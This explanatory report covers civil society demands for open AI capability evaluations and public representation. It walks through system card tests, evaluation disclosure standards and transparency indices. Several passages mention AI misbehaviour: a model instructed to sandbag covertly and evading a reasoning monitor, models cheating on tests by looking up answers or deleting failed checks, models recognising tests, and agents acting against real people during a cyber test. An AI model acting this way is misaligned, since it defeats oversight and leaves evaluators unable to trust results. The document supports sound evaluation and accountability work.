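# Civil society advocacy for open AI capability evaluations and public representation in AI governance

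## What are AI capability evaluations, and what do civil society groups ask for?

An AI capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, including things that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Governments run tests too. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

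Most people affected by AI capability evaluations can't see how the testers worked or question their conclusions. Civil society groups are organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer bodies, campaign groups and research nonprofits. They want outsiders to be able to check evaluations, and people who speak for the public to help set the rules based on them.

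### One test from start to finish

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, which some companies call a model card. This is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of tests. One of them, TroubleshootingBench, is a convenient example because it is small and OpenAI describes it in fair detail.

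The first step in an evaluation is to choose a risk, which OpenAI did itself. Its rulebook for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model counts as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It counts as "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or do the whole job without a human. OpenAI's staff then hypothesized that novices today are held back by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI published the two levels but showed the detailed attack scenarios behind them only to selected outside reviewers, because the details might help an attacker.

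For the tasks, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write out procedures they had personally used in the lab, and to change several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and fix the mistake. After independent experts reviewed the material, OpenAI had 52 procedures and 156 questions, which it keeps private. If the answers were on the internet, a model could have been trained on them and its score would partly measure memory, a problem testers call contamination. But keeping the questions private also means outsiders can't judge whether they are any good.

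Testers then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. This is called elicitation. If they don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can look safe. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software, and describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". Its write-up of TroubleshootingBench doesn't list the prompts or the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how thorough the elicitation was.

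A model might also deliberately underperform. On a different set of questions, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

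Astra answered 48.44% of TroubleshootingBench questions correctly. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. The company therefore also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct. That score was 63.46%, a difference of about 23 questions.

OpenAI set the test's threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 independent PhD experts, and Astra exceeded it on either count. OpenAI ran four tests at the High level and reported that Astra exceeded the threshold on three. One of those three results, on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit lab knowledge, depends on an adjustment for refusals. Astra scored 63.33% without the adjustment and 90% with it, against a threshold of 80%, so a reader who rejected the adjustment would count only two passes. OpenAI took the more cautious reading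 and treated Astra as High, while noting that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It is also considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because it regards the test as close to saturated, meaning that it may soon no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. That isn't obvious to outsiders from an upper-bound score of 63%, but a reviewer who had the questions could check.

The final step is the release decision. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI gave the public a summary and says the full report includes details useful to attackers, which is plausible. It names no outsider with a vote at this stage.

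These tests can affect how a company develops and releases a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff suspected contamination because, on one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that. They built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. After further tests by experts, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

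Some evaluators think release is the wrong moment to test. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A company's staff use a model for some time before the public does, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra during that period too.

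### Who runs the tests

In the TroubleshootingBench case, the developer tested its own model. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* divides this work into independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which specialists probe a model directly. Outsiders have very different amounts of control in each, so readers learn little from the phrase "externally tested" alone.

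METR, a research nonprofit, is a prominent example. The page for METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, most recently on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR marks 12 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free usage from companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and look at non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

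Other outside results reach the public through the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before release, and OpenAI summarised its findings in the system card. Companies are expanding this kind of work, and some now host embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Even so, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about the science and about the field's independence.

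Government institutes are the third kind of tester. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that institute staff built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute chose the risk, built the task and published the result, but it didn't decide on release because OpenAI had already put GPT-6.2 Astra on the market.

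GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the test, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol still stands, but the test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The cyber agency still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Government testing also carries risks. Staff at the AI Security Institute explain in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that they paused their riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against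 real people during one of them.

### The two demands

Outsiders can scrutinize an evaluation without everything being made public. They can reasonably ask for enough detail to judge the method, and for some qualified people to have access to the rest. Publishing the 156 lab questions would ruin the test, and publishing attack scenarios could do more harm.

Published detail lets outsiders check a developer's conclusions. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and found that the conclusion rested mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and found its judgement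 and ideas lacking. The result therefore depends heavily on who those people were and how they rated what they saw. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) argue more generally, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, that model reports show outsiders the method and allow third-party review, so it matters what developers leave out.

The other demand is for public interest representation, which means a formal role in decisions for people who speak for those affected rather than for commercial or government interests. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for an Advisory Forum. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, digital rights groups and the European consumer organisation BEUC complained that officials were setting up the forum too slowly and with too little transparency.

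Each demand is weak without the other. Suppose a consumer group won a seat on a body that approved models like Astra, but received only the word "High". Its representative couldn't ask why refusals counted as correct answers, or notice that one of the three passes depended on counting them that way. MCNAIR's reviewers, by contrast, had a good deal of information but no vote on the release. Information alone can still help, because a published result can embarrass a company or prompt an official warning, as the Zero Energy test did, but this works only when someone with power chooses to respond.

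### Who is asking

Evaluation nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio mostly want better evidence. METR currently proposes that developers work with it on questions about their internal use of AI and share the answers with the public. One such question is whether AI agents could do serious harm inside a company without anyone catching them.

AI safety campaigners want governments to act on that sort of evidence. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the campaign group Secure AI Now cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as a model for what the US Congress should require, and praises it for giving companies no approval rights over the final report. That praise is slightly overstated, because companies did approve which of their confidential information was included. Other campaigners want limits that apply regardless of test results. According to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for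 AI is not about stifling innovation*, the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel laureate, used an appearance at the United Nations in September 2025 to announce the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call, which had more than 200 prominent backers, urged governments to agree binding international safeguards by 2026. When world leaders discussed pacing AI development a year later, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the discussion on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a safety campaign group, but asked for practical solutions.

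Digital rights organisations approach AI through law and civil liberties. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19 and Bits of Freedom signed the Advisory Forum letter, which is about whom officials consult while putting a law into practice and has little to do with benchmark scores.

Consumer and labour bodies speak for people who meet AI as customers or at work. Some labour bodies have unexpectedly joined AI safety campaigners in signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. The signatories include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the main US union federation), the American Federation of Teachers and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the safety campaigners ControlAI and Pause AI. Children's groups have organised separately. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments make AI safe* presents ten measures from more than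 50 organisations and experts. Fraud, lost jobs and harm to children have little to do with virology questions, so these groups may not gain much from even a perfect biology test.

Coalitions based mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America raise a more basic objection about who owns the technology. Better disclosure by OpenAI would not address it. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* covers a joint statement by two of these coalitions, with 45 and 26 member organisations, ahead of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. They said that a handful of US and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. As a remedy, they propose "a South-led AI paradigm" (quoted in Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*).

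These categories overlap. Amnesty International signed both the Advisory Forum letter and the children's statement. After the UN meeting, both Southern coalitions joined three others in writing the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

### The call for a halt

Some groups think that better testing, however open, is not enough. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The timing was partly a response to AI companies. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly supported him, as AFP reported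 in *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The signatories took this as an admission that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, and argued that voluntary commitments had failed.

The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). It is addressed to investors as well as to governments and companies, and has five conditions for lifting the halt:

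- Independent assessors must check advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, with regulators able to get at the systems and information they need.
- Companies must disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and what they did about them.
- Companies must look for and prevent human rights and environmental harm along the whole supply chain, and they and their executives must face civil and criminal liability.
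- Governments must ban systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
- Critical sectors such as health and finance need strict controls.

The first two roughly restate the demand for scrutiny, but add the force of law and a halt until companies comply. The other three would apply even to a developer that tested honestly and published everything. They are the source of the disagreement with the evaluation nonprofits, which provide evidence about a risk but leave open how to act on it.

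A moratorium would still require evaluations. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, and someone would have to identify those models, mainly by testing them.

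## What must an evaluation report disclose for outsiders to judge it?

An evaluation report should give readers enough information to work out how the testers might have gone wrong. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer networks, reports a success rate of 30%, and concludes that the model is safe to release. Readers need to know much more than the score to tell whether that conclusion is sound or a serious mistake.

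### Reading a score of 30%

Say the model solved 12 of 40 tasks. With 40 different tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 9 or 16. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed success rate p, the number of tasks n, and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

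(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 of 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. A reader who sees only "30%" can't calculate it, because the answer depends heavily on the number of tasks:

| Tasks solved | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 120 of 400 | 30% | 26% to 35% |

If the developer considers a 40% success rate dangerous, only the 400-task result gives good reason to think the model succeeds less often than that.

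*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question might show whether the second is better, but outsiders can do this only if the evaluator publishes the results for each question.

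An interval also depends on assumptions about the tasks. If 30 of the 40 tasks involve the same software flaw, the test provides much less information than the formula implies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can rely on unstated assumptions and misstate the uncertainty.

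The number of attempts can matter even more than the number of tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An attacker who can easily retry cares about the 83%, but a reader who sees only "30%" may think the tool usually fails. A reader could also overestimate the tool if the developer allowed five attempts at every task and counted any success, because a score of 30% would then imply that a single attempt works only about 7% of the time.

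Both calculations assume that all the tasks are equally hard for the model, which is unlikely. It might solve the same 12 tasks every time and never solve the other 28, in which case five attempts would still give 30%. So if a developer publishes only the average for single attempts, the five-attempt figure could be anywhere between 30% and 83%. Publishing how often the model solved each task would narrow that range.

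Real system cards have the same gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, but no whole number of correct answers gives that figure, because 75 would be 48.08% and 76 would be 48.72%. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts, given partial credit or left out some questions, but readers can't tell which.

### What the testers measured

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what help they would need. The break-in test could be about a teenager attacking a small business or a professional team attacking a power grid. Readers who know which threat the developer meant can check whether the tasks match it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would require developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capabilities that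 would help.

Readers can also object that the developer chose the wrong harm to measure. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups argue that the highest-stakes decision is what to measure. The alliance applied NIST's draft to a test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race, and concluded that testers could follow the technical advice well and still miss the most important harms. The groups want results broken down by race, disability and other legally protected characteristics, because an average can hide a model's poor treatment of some people.

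Readers often learn more from an example task than from a description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning and reasoning, which would be very different results.

The report should also identify the exact model version tested and which safeguards were on. A developer might test an early version that is weaker than the one it releases. Refusals can also lower a model's score on tasks it could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore prefer tests both with and without safeguards. But they note that removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score, since OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards in place.

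Weak elicitation makes a score too low, but a score can also be too high if testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report, because they may find tricks that work only on those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to tune their methods on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on a separate set, which as a rule of thumb is 20–30% of the total. In a 40-task test, the final score would then be based on only 8 to 12 tasks, which puts the result near the top row of the table above. Readers therefore need to know how many tasks the testers kept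 back.

Outsiders also need to know how a test was scored. In OpenAI's report on o3, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required finding every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on that version, so the easier format had hidden a real improvement.

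Graders can also make mistakes. Many evaluators use an AI model to grade written answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders favoured models from their own family. In the housing test, people who checked the raw data found errors the automated scoring had missed. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up answers online or deleting a check they failed. A report should therefore disclose who or what graded the answers, how often human graders agreed, and whether anyone looked for cheating.

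Finally, 30% could be impressive or feeble depending on how well people do. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. (In one case the comparison was a little unfair to the humans, who had taken a harder version.)

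A poor human baseline can also mislead. OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, so it depends mainly on how two or three of them scored. If the experts were rushed or didn't care about the result, the threshold would be too low and the model would look more dangerous than it is. Readers need to know how many people took part, their qualifications, how long they had, what tools they could use and what reward they got for doing well.

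### Missing tests, limited access and movable thresholds

Suppose the developer of the break-in test started with 50 tasks and discarded 10 because of technical faults. The model's score on the full set would be 44% if it would have solved all ten discarded tasks, and 24% if it would have solved none. The faults may have been real, but readers who don't know that tasks were discarded can't question the decision.

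A developer could also run a test under several conditions and publish only the most reassuring result. The network wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. McCaslin and colleagues ask for results under alternative conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking. They cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, as a warning of what companies may do with unfavourable evidence. Their standard can't fully prevent this, because reviewers use it to score only the tests that appear in a report. A developer could therefore score well while leaving out a test that went badly.

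Disclosing access matters most when outside testers fail to find a capability. If they had two days with the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, their result is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The same result after several months with an unrestricted version and plenty of computing power is much stronger evidence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators state their level of access, computing resources, time and funding. A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

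Developers should also say what result would have changed their decision. If a developer sees the 30% and then declares it acceptable, readers can't tell whether it would also have accepted 45%. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose this, and to say whether they registered it with a credible outsider before testing. In their hypothetical example, a developer tells the UK and US institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The developer could still change its mind after seeing the results, but it would have to do so openly.

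### How the reporting proposals differ

STREAM is the most precise of the main proposals. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a threat
- how the authors built and scored it
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

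Each STREAM criterion has a minimum for half credit and further requirements for full credit. Some cover things that other proposals mostly ignore, such as how long staff had to consider the results before release, whether they disagreed, and how much better the model might perform after three to six months of improved elicitation. According to STREAM, a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise a test only if it satisfies every criterion that applies. STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a full description of a useless test can get top marks.

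STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Audit cards are broader and say more about the people involved. They have three principles, which are that evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. They also have six features:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
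- the integrity of the process, including how the auditors got the job and who paid them
- who reviewed the work and how others can correct it

Staufer and colleagues also ask when a result will go out of date, for instance after further training of the model. But they give much less detail on statistics and refer evaluators to other standards for the technical side.

The network's guidance is mostly about running a test properly and keeping records of it, including full logs of what the model did. It covers tuning, cheating and models that recognise a test in more detail than the others do. It applies only to automated tests and deliberately leaves out how to interpret the results. It also mostly leaves out AI agents, which plan and take actions by themselves, though the network says many of its practices apply to them. A realistic break-in test would use an agent, so developers would need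 other guidance as well.

The network's members had trouble agreeing on what to publish. After meeting in San Diego in 2025, they reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators should describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They left open how much to share and how flexible report templates should be. Canada's guidance is an attempt to answer the first question. It applies to all kinds of evaluation, makes openness the default, and adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer.

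STREAM and audit cards work best together. STREAM would help a reader spot a misleading score on the break-in test, and an audit card would help them notice that the testers had two days to test and stood to gain financially from a good result.

### What real reports leave out

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because the cards were among the most detailed at the time. Of 23 criteria, at least one card fully met eight and partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion. Even the best-reported test in the Claude card met only 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

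All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they may have been unusually strict or attached to their own criteria, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing. The age of the scores is a bigger problem, because nobody seems to have published a STREAM scoring of the 2026 system cards. The missing prompts and attempt count for TroubleshootingBench suggest that at least the gap on elicitation remains.

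Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 reports on advanced models from October 2023 to February 2025, by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on every principle and feature, and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested, at 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. The three-point scale is crude, but that is unlikely to account for scores this low. Only three of the 20 reports disclosed anything about how the organisation chose evaluators, their contracts or conflicts of interest, and those three mostly described the people who provided human baselines rather than the evaluators.

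Ordinary benchmark scores come with even less detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The paper also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a result. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained about 17% on average. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second result to compare it with. Most of these benchmarks have little to do with dangerous capabilities, and the figures are better evidence of the field's reporting habits than of what system cards disclose.

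*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives a more favourable impression. It scored the documentation of 50 models against its own framework and found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, though most providers fell below 60%. The largest gaps were in tests for deception, false statements and child safety. The framework covers a model's documentation as a whole, so a company can score well and still omit what a reader needs to check a particular test.

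These scores aren't comparable, because each team used a different checklist. But the first three studies all suggest that developers usually say what they tested and how the model scored, and much less often give the details someone would need to challenge the result.

### The case for secrecy

Some of these omissions have good explanations. Developers and evaluators have four main reasons for keeping details private.

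Some details would help attackers, which is a strong reason to withhold particular questions, answers and attack methods, but not the number of tasks or attempts. Nor does it rule out publishing an example question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped found, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that each report of a biological benchmark include one, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Yet none of the cards that Reed and colleagues examined a few months later included an example question.

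Another reason to withhold questions is contamination, since published questions can end up in training data. ISED argues that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because a developer could use even a partial release to generate similar ones for training. To check for contamination, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. It also adds canary strings, distinctive bits of text that can reveal whether a model has trained on a test.

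This argument supports keeping test questions from the public, but it is awkward for developers that write their own tests, because even a private test leaves the questions with the company that trains the model. If contamination is the worry, an outsider should hold them, and ISED thinks impartial third parties are well suited to the job. The US government has started something similar. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST will test models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

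Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details partly because those details are commercially valuable. That seems plausible for specialised software that improves a model's performance, but much less so for the number of human experts or the width of a confidence interval. But reviewers most need to see the valuable methods, since rivals or attackers may eventually discover them. Reed and colleagues propose that developers show the full details to an independent party, who can then say publicly whether the elicitation was good enough.

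The last reason is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. Later models may learn what a test looks like from published prompts and transcripts, which is a reason to keep the prompts private, but readers still need to know whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. The network tells evaluators to report any output in which a model identifies its situation as a test, and to discuss what this means for the result. A model may also recognise a test without any sign of it in the output, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that yet. More disclosure won't solve this problem, but it would at least stop readers from assuming that a model that does well in a test will behave the same way outside it.

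### Tiered disclosure

Proposals usually give different audiences different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers; and developers, who may need to know about specific weaknesses to fix them. A developer that tests its own model already has all the information, so it is more useful to separate a public summary, a fuller version for vetted reviewers and a complete record for a regulator.

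For the break-in test, the public summary could include the result (12 out of 40), the number of attempts, the interval, the safeguards, the human baseline, one redacted task, the number of dropped tasks and the threshold. None of that would help an attacker much. Vetted reviewers would also see all 40 tasks, the prompts and the transcripts. The regulator would get everything, including abandoned tests and internal disagreements, and could demand more.

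Reviewers connect these tiers by making public statements about what they saw. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving out sensitive details if it confirms that it showed them to an independent party, who then makes a statement about them. When SecureBio redacts something from its own reports, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio also says that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide poor performance.

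This is much better than having to publish everything or nothing. But the public still has to trust several people. A reviewer's statement that "elicitation followed best practice" may summarize weeks of argument, and nobody outside can check whether the reviewer was right. Reviewers could help by listing what they saw and saying whether any of them disagreed with the developer's conclusion.

Reviewers also have to trust the developer to disclose every test. They can examine the 40 disclosed tasks, but they have little chance of discovering another test that the developer ran and never mentioned. Staufer and colleagues accept that better reporting doesn't solve this problem and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A regulator that could search a company's records might find the missing test, but the public would then depend on the regulator to look for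 it, understand it and act on it.

It also matters who gets vetted. For a biology test, developers and governments will naturally choose biosecurity experts, who can judge whether a lab question is realistic. They are less likely to think of a fair housing group. Yet the groups that wrote to NIST were worried mainly about harms the testers hadn't thought to measure, and a panel of the testers' fellow specialists may well overlook the same harms.

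## How do outside groups expose what companies leave out?

Outside groups can read everything a developer publishes and record what is missing, though they can't search its files. Some groups score companies against a list of questions and rank them. Others compare each new model with what its developer promised. These groups can't force a company to publish anything, so they mostly rely on embarrassing companies that leave things out.

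### How the two main indices work

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their flagship AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and newest edition, and took a year to produce. The researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, each describing something a company should disclose. Thirty-four are about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, including evaluations, and 36 are about how people use it. The researchers then asked 23 companies to fill in a report, and seven agreed. For another six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched the companies' public documents with help from an AI agent.

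Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and had a week to send a first response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company's final score is the number of indicators it satisfied.

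The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company conduct more broadly, including safety research, whistleblowing and military work. For the Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

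| Company | Transparency Index 2024 | Transparency Index 2025 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | – | 14 | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | – | F (0.33) |

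OpenAI's drop from C+ to C in the Safety Index means very little. The company's score is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text of the full report.

The falls in the transparency index are larger but also hard to interpret. The average dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators the same, added 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. Still, some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it trained its model on Microsoft's cloud, but disclosed nothing on that question in 2025. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, so the harder list of indicators didn't make a lower score inevitable.

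### What the indices found about evaluations

Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published results from capability tests. Only two, IBM and AI21 Labs, released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. Fewer companies reported on risk, with only four publishing the results of risk evaluations when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are more willing to publish capability scores because good scores help sell products, whereas disclosing risks could expose them to lawsuits.

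Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, named the outsiders they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta and xAI did not.

In the Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade for risk assessment, a C+. The panel mostly criticized companies for work they hadn't done. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing fitted in with its own staff's use of a model, and its disclosure wasn't reassuring, because the outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

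One panelist also objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. Out of concern about housing discrimination, the National Fair Housing Alliance made much the same objection to NIST's draft guidance.

### How far to trust the rankings

The companies' ranking depends heavily on what the scorers count. Nine of the transparency index's 100 indicators deal with a model's capabilities and risks, and a reader who cares only about evaluations might ignore the rest. On those nine, OpenAI ties with Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, at four points each, although Writer finished 37 points ahead overall. Google drops from fifth place to joint ninth, behind Meta and DeepSeek.

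OpenAI does so much worse on the full list partly because it earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs. Those points matter a lot to an author whose books may be in the training data or a town worried about its water supply, but much less to someone who wants to know whether the model could help build a weapon.

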